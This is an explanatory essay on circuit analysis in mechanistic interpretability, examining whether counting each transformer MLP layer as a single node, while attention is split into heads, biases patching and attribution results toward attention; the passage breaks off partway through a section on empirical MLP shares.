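# Whether treating each MLP layer as one node biases circuit analyses toward attention

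## What are the nodes of a circuit graph, and why is an MLP layer left whole?

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces a particular behavior. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. The researcher treats a language model as a graph, whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges are the routes by which one part affects another. They then look for a circuit, which is a small subgraph responsible for the behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this definition to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, chooses the right name to end a sentence, and much later work has followed its example.

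The definition does not specify what counts as a part. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, alternates attention layers and MLP layers. By convention, researchers split each attention layer into its heads, often a dozen or more, but keep each MLP layer as a single node, although it contains thousands of neurons. This uneven split may make attention look more important than it is, depending on what the two kinds of layer do and how researchers test them.

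### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the "residual stream". Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess. Because the layers only add to the stream, an early layer's output can reach any later layer directly, so a circuit graph has edges between parts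 many layers apart.

Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Each attention head first computes a "value" vector from the stream at every position. For each receiving position, it then takes a weighted average of the values at that position and the earlier ones. The weights, which form the head's attention pattern, come from comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each source position. The head then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Standard software joins the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own output. This equivalence justifies treating heads as separate nodes.

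An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix to get a longer vector, which has 3,072 entries in GPT-2 small. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by an output matrix to come back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is an MLP neuron, and its activation is the single number that stands there after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the activations, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the columns of the output matrix. Apart from a constant, the output of the layer is then

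a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂.

An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, just as an attention layer's output is a sum over its heads. The algebra therefore gives no reason to split attention layers into heads while leaving MLP layers whole.

Most interpretability researchers use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the MLP, but not every study does. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit for finding circuits. By default, the toolkit scores the entries of an MLP layer's output (768 in GPT-2 small), but it can score the hidden units instead. Each output entry mixes contributions from all the hidden units, so the two choices can give quite different circuits.

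*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head and an MLP neuron together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The head, in the first layer, copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The neuron, in the next layer, responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". In a graph with whole-layer MLP nodes, the second step would appear as "MLP, layer 1", and a reader could not tell whether it used one neuron or a thousand.

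### How researchers test for a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. The researcher first picks a behavior, a set of prompts that bring it out and a number that measures it. The researcher then chooses the granularity, meaning the units that will serve as nodes. Finally, a long series of patching experiments removes the parts and connections that the behavior can do without. The paper lists heads with MLP layers, individual neurons, and nodes split by token position among the possible choices of node. *AtP* (2024), which develops a fast approximation to patching, also allows for one MLP node per layer or one per neuron.

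Activation patching means replacing an activation inside the model with its value from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The researcher first runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt normally, and finally runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one node, such as a single attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, that node carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

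The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch. The patch has recovered 4 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the node scores 0.5.

This kind of score always depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a famous building, so a part of the model that handles only these shared facts will score zero, no matter how much the model needs it. The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behavior, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the node is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that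 the two tests can identify different nodes of the same circuit.

Ablation, also known as knockout, removes a node's information. The simplest version sets the node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, which they attribute to zero being an arbitrary value and to later parts of the model that may depend on the node's average output as if it were a constant. They preferred to replace the output with its mean over a set of similar prompts. In the landmark example, a mean taken over many landmarks would keep the information that a place name should come next, but not which place.

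Ablation also gives the standard test of a finished circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behavior remains. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, define this faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the measure of the behavior, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The value can exceed 1, because models contain some parts that work against the right answer and a circuit may omit them.

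### The imbalance in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has been the field's standard test model, and the conventional graph divides it unevenly, giving each attention head its own node but leaving each MLP layer whole. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists defaults of 12 layers, 12 heads in each attention layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. The 144 heads and 12 MLP layers make 156 nodes, the count that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also uses. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) lists 3,072 hidden neurons per MLP layer, or 36,864 in all.

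A head has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), each 768 by 64. An MLP layer has two matrices, each 768 by 3,072. The weight totals below leave out the small bias terms.

| Unit | Number in the model | Weights in each | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 144 | 196,608 | 28.3 million |
| Whole MLP layer | 12 | 4,718,592 | 56.6 million |
| Single MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1,536 | 56.6 million |

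One MLP node holds 24 times as many weights as one head. The MLP layers make up under 8% of the nodes but hold two thirds of the weights in the transformer's blocks. The number of weights is only a rough guide to how much a node computes, and a large node may matter little for a given behavior. Still, ranking the nodes in such a graph by importance means comparing components of very different sizes.

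Splitting the MLP layers into neurons reverses the imbalance. Of the 37,008 nodes, all but 144 are neurons, and each head has 128 times as many weights as a neuron.

Newer models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits in five models whose conventional graphs range from 234 nodes, in Google's Gemma 2 2B, to 1,188, in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 4B's 36 MLP layers are 3% of its nodes. When Li and Subramani used neurons as nodes instead, each model had between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

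### Where the convention came from

Li and Subramani trace the usual choice of nodes to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. Most of that paper concerns toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues focused on attention partly because attention heads had no counterpart in the vision networks that researchers had studied before, and so needed new methods. Another reason was that they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they call a major weakness of their work. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because many heads interact with MLPs, they thought one could understand less than a third of a model from attention alone.

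Attention was also easier to analyze mathematically. With its attention pattern held fixed, a head is a linear map, so researchers can multiply its matrices with those of other heads, or with the unembedding matrix, to find its effect on the logits. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this, and researchers have to find out what each neuron responds to and what it does downstream.

Attention patterns are also easy to inspect. For any prompt, a head's pattern is a grid showing how much each token draws on each earlier one, and a person can often guess the head's job from it. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads" in this way. Such a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it forward, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. Heads with such clear jobs were well suited to circuit diagrams. A neuron has only one value per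 token, and a person has to compare its values across many texts to work out what it means.

Those comparisons gave discouraging results at first. Elhage and colleagues could form hypotheses mainly about neurons very early in the model, at about 5% of its depth, many of which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Neurons had seemed like good units in theory because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which should favor aligning concepts with individual neurons. They suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that any one neuron responds to several unrelated things. In a note added to the paper in February 2023, co-author Chris Olah cited later evidence that typical neurons in language models do mix meanings in this way.

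Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most work on circuits has either used coarse nodes or trained auxiliary networks to find better units than single neurons, "out of a belief that the neuron basis is uninterpretable". Their own results on grammatical agreement go against that belief.

The computation required was another obstacle to splitting MLP layers into neurons, especially for analyses of edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In GPT-2 small, the twelve whole MLP layers have 66 possible connections, one for each pair of an earlier and a later layer. If every neuron is a node, each pair has 3,072 times 3,072 connections, about 623 million in total. The conventional graph is far smaller, although its size depends on how one counts the inputs. Conmy and colleagues give 32,000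 edges for GPT-2 small, counting separate query, key and value inputs for each head. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives 2,041, which is the number one gets if all the heads of a layer share a single input. Even modest refinements add many edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node, and its graph of GPT-2 small has nearly 600,000 edges on short sentences about two people. Its graph of the larger Llama-3-8B has over 25 million.

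Such numbers were impractical for early automated methods. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, works backward from the output, testing edges one at a time and deleting those whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) attributes its focus on heads and MLP layers to the need to finish in a reasonable time.

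Compute is less of an obstacle now, at least for nodes. Newer methods compute attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching a node. EAP-IG multiplies the difference in a node's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output measure, averaged over several points between the prompts. RelP needs only one backward pass. Both methods score all nodes together, which let Li and Subramani rank hundreds of thousands of neurons on 1,000 examples per task. Neuron-level search is now feasible, though *CircuitKIT* warns that it still takes more compute.

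By then the convention was reinforcing itself, because researchers tested new search methods against the small set of circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, which was the best reference available. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it recovered such circuits, while noting that the measure was imperfect. A part that the earlier researchers left out counts as an error in such a test, even if the model uses it. The test also gives researchers a reason to keep the old units. Hsu and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition, can in principle handle any part of a transformer, including MLPs, but they searched only for circuits made of heads, "to be comparable to prior work", and left MLPs to future research. The 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper also kept to heads, because the reference circuits are largely defined at that level.

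*Circuit Condensation*, from August 2026, still gives each attention head its own node and each MLP layer a single node in all eight models it covers, which have up to about four billion parameters. The reasons for this convention concern what researchers could interpret, compute and compare, and are not evidence about how much MLPs contribute to a behavior.

### What "biased toward attention" can mean

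The complaint that circuit analysis is biased toward attention could mean any of three separate faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The first is selection, where MLPs are missing from the circuit although the behavior depends on them. This can happen because a search gives them low scores or because nobody tested them. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name consists of 26 heads and no MLPs, but they state that they did not intervene on MLPs in the experiments that produced it, so the MLPs are absent by design. A high faithfulness score does not rule out this kind of omission. When Hsu and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits made of heads, the baseline ∅ is the model with all heads ablated, and MLPs are never candidate nodes. A perfect score therefore shows that the chosen heads can stand in for all the heads, but not that the MLPs contribute nothing.

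Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can attribute to an attention head an effect that MLPs helped produce. The technique restricts a patch to chosen routes between nodes, so as to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The researcher gives one head its activation from a different prompt, freezes all other heads at their original values and lets the MLPs recompute. Any resulting change at the target counts as the head's direct effect, even if the head's output passed through three MLP layers that transformed it into something the head itself never wrote. This definition is reasonable for studying how heads interact, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes "direct effect" to mean that no other part of the model was involved.

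Some circuit analyses include MLPs but never explain what they do, which is a fault of description. The clearest case is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023), which is also the source of the best-known warning about whole-layer nodes. Lieberum et al. studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They measured how much each attention head and each MLP layer adds directly to the logit of the correct letter, and found that 45 nodes account for 80% of the total positive effect. Of these, 32 are heads and 13 are MLP layers. MLPs were well represented, because Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and only 80 MLP layers, so about one MLP layer in six made the list, compared with fewer than one head in a hundred.

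Lieberum and colleagues focused their explanations almost entirely on the attention heads, which they sorted into four groups by attention pattern. The most interesting group attends to the label of the right answer and copies it to the output. For these heads, they reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions, tested them on altered prompts and wrote pseudocode for what the heads do. For the MLP layers, they plotted how much each layer adds to the score of each answer letter and observed that most layers strongly favor one or two letters. They warned that treating a full MLP layer as one node "hides the number and identity of the individual neurons which are active", along with what each neuron does. They said they kept the layers whole simply because they had not investigated MLPs more deeply, and they recommended that future work use single neurons as units, or groups of neurons in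 case of superposition. A more accurate score for the whole layer would not have shown what its neurons compute, because such a score measures only how much the layer matters.

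## How could a whole-layer node distort the account of a circuit?

An uneven graph can lead an analysis to leave MLPs out of a circuit, attribute MLP computation to attention heads, or include MLP layers without explaining what they do. At least five mechanisms could cause these errors. Some bias the analysis against MLPs, while others make an MLP layer look more important than anything inside it. In the examples below, numbers without a named source are invented for illustration.

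### Cancellation inside a layer

Many circuit searches rank nodes by attribution scores. The simplest kind, a first-order score, uses the gradient at a single point and so treats the rest of the model as linear. An MLP layer's first-order score is the sum of its neurons' scores.

Let y be the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream at one token position, and let Δy be its value on the clean prompt minus its value on the corrupted prompt. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to y, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of y. The layer's score is the dot product

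s = Δy · g.

Apart from a constant, y is the sum of each neuron's activation aᵢ times its output column wᵢ. The constant is the same on both prompts and drops out of the difference, so Δy is the sum of the terms Δaᵢwᵢ. Substituting this into the score gives

s = Δa₁(w₁ · g) + Δa₂(w₂ · g) + … + Δa₃₀₇₂(w₃₀₇₂ · g).

A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding its column to the stream, so by the chain rule, wᵢ · g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to aᵢ. Each term of the sum is therefore the score the neuron would have as its own node.

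The terms can be positive or negative. Suppose one neuron's activation is higher by 2 on the clean prompt and its column has a dot product of 1.5 with g, so its score is +3.0. Another neuron's activation is higher by 1.4 and its column has a dot product of −2 with g, so its score is −2.8. If no other neuron in the layer changes, the layer's score is 0.2.

Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique, that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, just as an MLP layer's is the sum of its neurons' scores. But in the conventional graph, researchers rank each head separately, while they add up the neurons' scores and rank only the total. Two heads with scores of +3.0 and −2.8 would both rank near the top by absolute value, the order *AtP* uses. An MLP layer made up of two neurons with those scores would score only 0.2, and a cutoff of 1.0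 would remove it.

GPT-2 small has an attention layer whose heads have opposing effects. Wang and colleagues studied how the model picks the right name to end a sentence. They found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output and "negative name mover" heads that push against it. Layer 10 has one of each among its strongest heads, with head 10.0 raising the logit difference and head 10.7 lowering it. If they had scored each attention layer as one node, the two effects would have partly offset each other. Because they treated heads separately, both are in the published circuit.

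A value of 0.2 is right for the MLP layer as a unit, since its two neurons together barely change the output, but the two heads together also barely change it. Including the heads in a ranking while dropping the layer therefore means applying different standards to the same situation.

Cancellation can also happen across prompts. If a node scores +2 on half of the prompt pairs and −2 on the other half, its average is zero. *AtP* avoids this by taking the absolute value on each pair before averaging, which gives 2. This step doesn't prevent cancellation between neurons, because the whole-layer score for each pair has already added their contributions together. Cancellation can also happen within a head, since its score is a sum over the entries of its output and over token positions.

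Of the three faults, cancellation supports the claim about selection. When the effects of an MLP layer's neurons cancel out, a search that uses layer scores can drop the layer even though its neurons strongly affect the behavior.

### Many small contributions

The same sum can inflate an MLP layer's score. If each of the 3,072 neurons scores only +0.001, the layer scores about 3.1. It would outrank a head that scores 2.5 by doing one identifiable job, although no single neuron in the layer has an effect that a researcher would notice.

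This matters for searches that keep a fixed share of the nodes. Li and Subramani, for example, kept the top K% of nodes by attribution score on each prompt, with K between 1 and 30, and counted each head and each whole MLP layer as one node. In GPT-2 small, the top 10% of the conventional graph is about 16 nodes. If the small contributions within each MLP layer happened to agree in sign, they could add up to a score high enough to put all 12 layers in that group, leaving about four places for the 144 heads. Li and Subramani did find that MLP layers made up a larger share of their component-level circuits than of the nodes overall, which is at least consistent with an effect of node size.

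The size of whole-layer nodes is therefore evidence against the claim that they leave MLPs out, but it supports the complaint that they describe MLPs poorly. A layer score of 3.1 could come from one strong neuron, from a few dozen that work together, or from a slight shift in all of them. In the first two cases, a researcher would have something to explain. In the last, there may be no separate mechanism, and including the layer in a circuit diagram could wrongly suggest one.

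### Redundancy

Two parts of a model can do the same job. Suppose MLP layers A and B supply the same signal, which is worth 4 points of logit difference, and either layer alone is enough for the full effect. Ablating just one layer changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal, but ablating both removes all 4 points. A researcher who tests one node at a time would conclude that neither layer matters.

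Nanda compares this situation, for patches in each direction, with the opposite one, where the model needs both parts. In the table below, "restoring" a layer means putting its clean activation into the corrupted run, and each entry is the change in the logit difference.

| Test | Either layer is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one layer | 0 | 4 |
| Ablate both layers | 4 | 4 |
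| Restore one layer | 4 | 0 |

Ablating single nodes misses the redundant pair, and restoring single nodes misses the pair that must work together.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all of their name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than they expected. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun doing the same job. Nanda calls this serial redundancy, in which a later part changes its behavior when an earlier one fails, as opposed to parallel redundancy, in which both parts do the job all the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, may have caused the model to develop backups.

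Wang and colleagues also proposed a test for completeness. They call a circuit complete if it and the full model perform alike after the researcher removes the same set of nodes from both. Consider a circuit that contains layer A but not its twin B. It is perfectly faithful, because A alone supplies all 4 points. But after the researcher removes A from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something. Wang and colleagues' own circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. All of the removed sets consisted of heads, and the MLPs stayed intact in both the circuit and the model, so this version of the test could not have shown that the circuit lacked an MLP.

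Redundancy between MLP layers can produce the selection fault. A published observation from the name task fits this explanation: knocking out single MLP layers after the first did little, while knocking them all out together destroyed the behavior. But redundancy can also bias the analysis toward MLPs. Suppose ten parts of one layer carry the same signal and any five are enough for the behavior. Ablating them one at a time has no effect if they are heads, but if they are neurons in a whole-layer node, one ablation removes all ten and shows the full effect. Nanda expects superposition to make such duplication common among neurons, since on a narrow set of prompts each neuron that carries a feature may be enough to partly restore the behavior. Splitting an MLP layer into neurons can therefore make redundancy harder to detect.

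### MLPs that recompute during path patching

Path patching, as Wang and colleagues first defined it, measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a later part of the model (the receiver) without going through any other head. The receiver is either a query, key or value input of later heads or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. In a typical original prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, whom the model has to name. The new prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

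1. Run the new prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again. Overwrite the sender's output with its value from the new prompt, and hold every other head at its value from the original prompt. Recompute each MLP layer from whatever now stands in the stream. Record the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite the receiver with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

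Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop in the logit difference means the route from sender to receiver matters.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route through an intermediate head but leaves the routes through MLPs open. Suppose the sender's output reaches the receiver by two routes. The direct route along the residual stream changes the logit difference by 0.5. The other route goes through an MLP layer, which turns the output into a signal that the receiver responds to much more strongly, and adds another 2.5. Path patching would give a head-to-head effect of 3.0. If the researcher also held the MLP layer fixed in step 3, the result would be 0.5.

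Many routes through MLPs can connect two heads. Head 3.0, in layer 3, is one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to detect repeated names, and it affects head 7.9, in layer 7, among other receivers. Four MLP layers lie between these two heads. A signal can pass through any combination of the four or skip them all, which makes 16 routes, 15 of which include at least one MLP. The count doesn't show how much of the effect each route carries. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) cites earlier work on residual networks in which a small set of relatively shallow paths often carried most of the effect, so the route that skips all four MLPs could still dominate.

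Wang and colleagues chose this definition because the task depends on moving information between token positions, and they mainly wanted to know how heads pass it to one another. But the definition makes the head appear to produce alone an effect that it shares with the MLP. Crediting the whole 2.5 to the MLP layer would also be wrong, because the layer could not transform the information until the head delivered it.

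Later versions of the technique can separate the routes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* describes how to rewrite the model's graph so that a part whose output goes to several places has a separate copy for each. Every path then has its own copy of the input, so a researcher can change the prompt for one path and leave the others as they were. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how the same model compares years, used path patching with both heads and MLPs as nodes. It could, for instance, test the direct route from MLP layer 10 to the logits while excluding effects through later components. Whole-layer nodes are enough to fix this fault, since the researcher only needs to know that a route passes through an MLP, but they don't show what the MLP did to the signal.

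### One node, one penalty

Some searches find a circuit by training masks on the model's nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* gives each node a mask between 0 and 1, where 1 passes on the node's clean activation and 0 passes on its corrupted one. The masks are trained to preserve the model's behavior while keeping a size penalty low. This penalty is a constant times a sum with one term per mask. If the masks cover heads and whole MLP layers, keeping an MLP layer adds about the same penalty as keeping a head, although the layer has 24 times as many weights in GPT-2 small.

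Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per node and an MLP layer adds 0.3 points of performance, all from 200 of its neurons. The search keeps the layer because its contribution exceeds the penalty, and the other 2,872 neurons, which contribute nothing, stay with it at no extra penalty. If each neuron were a node with the same penalty, the total penalty for the 200 useful neurons would be 20 points, and the search would discard them all. The result therefore depends on the penalty per node as much as on the model. The pruning paper uses separate penalties for each level of detail, which is one of several ways to correct for node size.

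The paper's results on GPT-2 fit this account. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with the pronoun that matches a name. An earlier method, which prunes edges between heads and whole layers, removed 104 of the 144 heads but none of the 12 MLP layers. The new method, which masks layers, heads and neurons together, removed nine MLP layers and, by the paper's percentages, almost two thirds of the neurons in the other three. Both circuits still got about 98% of the test sentences right. The comparison is only suggestive, because the methods differ in more than how they penalize keeping each component. An edge method drops a node only after removing every edge attached to it, which may be why the earlier method kept all the MLP layers.

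Counting a whole MLP layer as one node makes a search for small circuits more likely to keep MLPs. Like the size of the layer, this weighs against the claim that whole-layer nodes bias the selection of components toward attention. But counting this way also doesn't reward the search for leaving out parts of a layer, which supports the claim that whole-layer nodes bias the description of the circuit.

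Node counts can also mislead readers of a finished circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 20 heads and five MLP layers is 80% attention by node count, but the MLP layers hold about 86% of its weights. Neither figure measures what the parts contribute to the behavior, but readers see the node count in a circuit diagram.

### Where the sum over neurons breaks down

The examples of cancellation and size depend on the formula for first-order scores. The formula gives these scores exactly, but they only estimate the effect of patching.

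The simplest failure involves two neurons whose effects depend on each other. Suppose both have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later part of the model multiplies their activations to give the logit difference. The logit difference is then also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the scores for each neuron and for the layer that contains them under four methods. The first two methods start from the clean prompt, and real patching puts in the corrupted value.

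| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum of the two | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real patching | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one shared path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, a separate path per node | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With real patching, the two neurons' separate effects add up to twice their joint effect, because removing either neuron destroys the behavior and so does removing both. In general, the effect of patching a layer is the sum of its neurons' separate effects plus terms for their interactions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the leading interaction terms, one for each pair of parts. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons, so even tiny interactions could add up.

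With integrated gradients, the averaging that EAP-IG uses, whether the neurons' scores add up to the layer's depends on which points between the two prompts the researcher chooses. In EAP-IG, as Li and Subramani describe it, all nodes share one straight path between the corrupted and the clean input. The derivation above still works in that case, with the averaged gradient in place of g. Arora and colleagues also used a version that moves each node's activation along its own path while the rest of the input stays as it was. If computed exactly, that version gives each node's real patching effect, so the neurons' scores need not add up to the layer's. With RelP, the scores do add up, because it takes a single gradient from a linearized copy of the model.

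Nanda warns that even first-order scores cannot be added across layers. Suppose a head has an effect of 2, all of which passes through a later MLP layer that also scores 2. The two scores add up to 4, but the output changes by only 2. The total score of all heads and the total score of all MLP layers therefore cannot be read as attention's and the MLPs' shares of a behavior.

The estimates can also be poor for single nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared first-order scores for edges with real patching and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to nine billion parameters. On the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of real effects. They trace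 most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network, not to the patched part. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

Gradient-based estimates are more doubtful for large nodes. A single neuron makes a small change to the residual stream, and Zhang and Wang found that scores for neurons after the nonlinearity had little curvature to correct. A second-order correction cut their error by only 2–7%, compared with 72–90% for heads. *AtP* likewise expects gradient methods to work better on heads and neurons than on full layers, though its experiments did not include full layers. However, Nanda's experiments on the name task in GPT-2 small gave good estimates for every attention and MLP layer except the first MLP. He still expects the method to do badly on circuits in which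 a few MLPs matter a lot.

*AtP* describes how first-order estimates can also fail for attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the key at that token barely change the attention weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the weight is 0.99 on the clean prompt, and patching the key would lower it to 0.1. The first-order estimate predicts a fall of about 0.07, when the real fall is 0.89. The same error affects the estimate for any earlier head or MLP that acts through this key. In Zhang and Wang's test on the name task, head 4.11, which Wang and colleagues had found to copy information from one token to the next, ranked seventh by real patching but only 27th by first-order score, so a search that relied on the estimate could leave out an important head.

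Theory alone therefore doesn't determine which way whole-layer nodes bias a circuit. Suppose every neuron in an MLP layer has a score of size 0.01. If all the signs agree, the layer scores 30.7 and would top almost any ranking. If the signs are random, it typically scores about 0.55, positive or negative, and if half are positive and half negative, it scores exactly zero. The individual neurons are equally strong in all three cases, and which case a particular layer and behavior resemble has to be measured.

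## Do circuits built from heads and whole MLP layers leave the MLPs out?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name contains no MLPs because they did not test any. Automated searches usually score heads and MLP layers together and can select either. If treating each MLP layer as one node makes these searches miss MLPs, their circuits should contain few MLP layers.

Comparisons with hand-built circuits cannot settle this question. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG and tested how well it recovered the hand-built circuit for the name task. That circuit has no MLPs, so they left MLPs out of the comparison too, and they call the result "likely somewhat flawed" for this reason. A more direct test is to run searches that can select MLP layers and count how many they select.

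### How many MLP layers do searches select?

Li and Subramani ran such searches on six tasks in five models. Two tasks require computation: adding two-digit numbers and evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In two others, the prompt contains the answer: indirect object identification (IOI), which is the name task that Wang and colleagues studied, and a multiple-choice question about an object's color. The last two are the easier and harder parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

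Each prompt has a corrupted partner with a different answer. For addition the partner is another sum, for IOI the two names swap roles, and for multiple-choice questions the options change order. Li and Subramani scored each head and MLP layer by its estimated effect on the log-probability of the right answer, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. The top K% of nodes on a prompt form that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit contains every node in at least a share P of its prompt circuits. The main comparisons use K = 10% and P = 50%, as do the figures below unless otherwise noted.

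The table shows how much of each graph and of each task circuit consists of MLP layers. The circuit figures are averages over the six tasks.

| Model | MLP layers in the graph | Share of nodes | Share of circuit, EAP-IG | Share of circuit, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 of 234 nodes | 11% | 94% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 26 of 234 nodes | 11% | 98% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 of 700 nodes | 4% | 34% | 37% |
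| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 28 of 700 nodes | 4% | 37% | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 of 1,188 nodes | 3% | 33% | 30% |

In all 60 combinations of model, task and method, MLP layers make up a larger share of the circuit's nodes than of the full graph's. Picking nodes at random would make the two shares about equal. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG selects an average of 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP layers per prompt, depending on the task, but only 42 to 53 of the 672 heads. For addition, it selects all 28 layers on nearly every prompt.

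The exact shares matter less than this general pattern, partly because they depend on the size of the circuit. MLP layers make up 60% to 100% of the EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B when K is 1%, but only 11% to 14% when K is 30%. The share falls because the model has only 28 MLP layers, and all of them together would be just 13% of a circuit with 210 nodes.

The MLP share of a circuit also depends on the attribution method, most of all in the Gemma models. On four of the six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest EAP-IG circuits contain only MLP layers and the smallest RelP circuits contain only heads. Those circuits have one or two nodes each, but the two methods' larger circuits differ too. In the two Llama models, only 15% to 45% of the nodes that appear in either method's circuit for a task appear in both. The 94% MLP share reported for a Gemma circuit therefore depends as much on EAP-IG as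 on Gemma.

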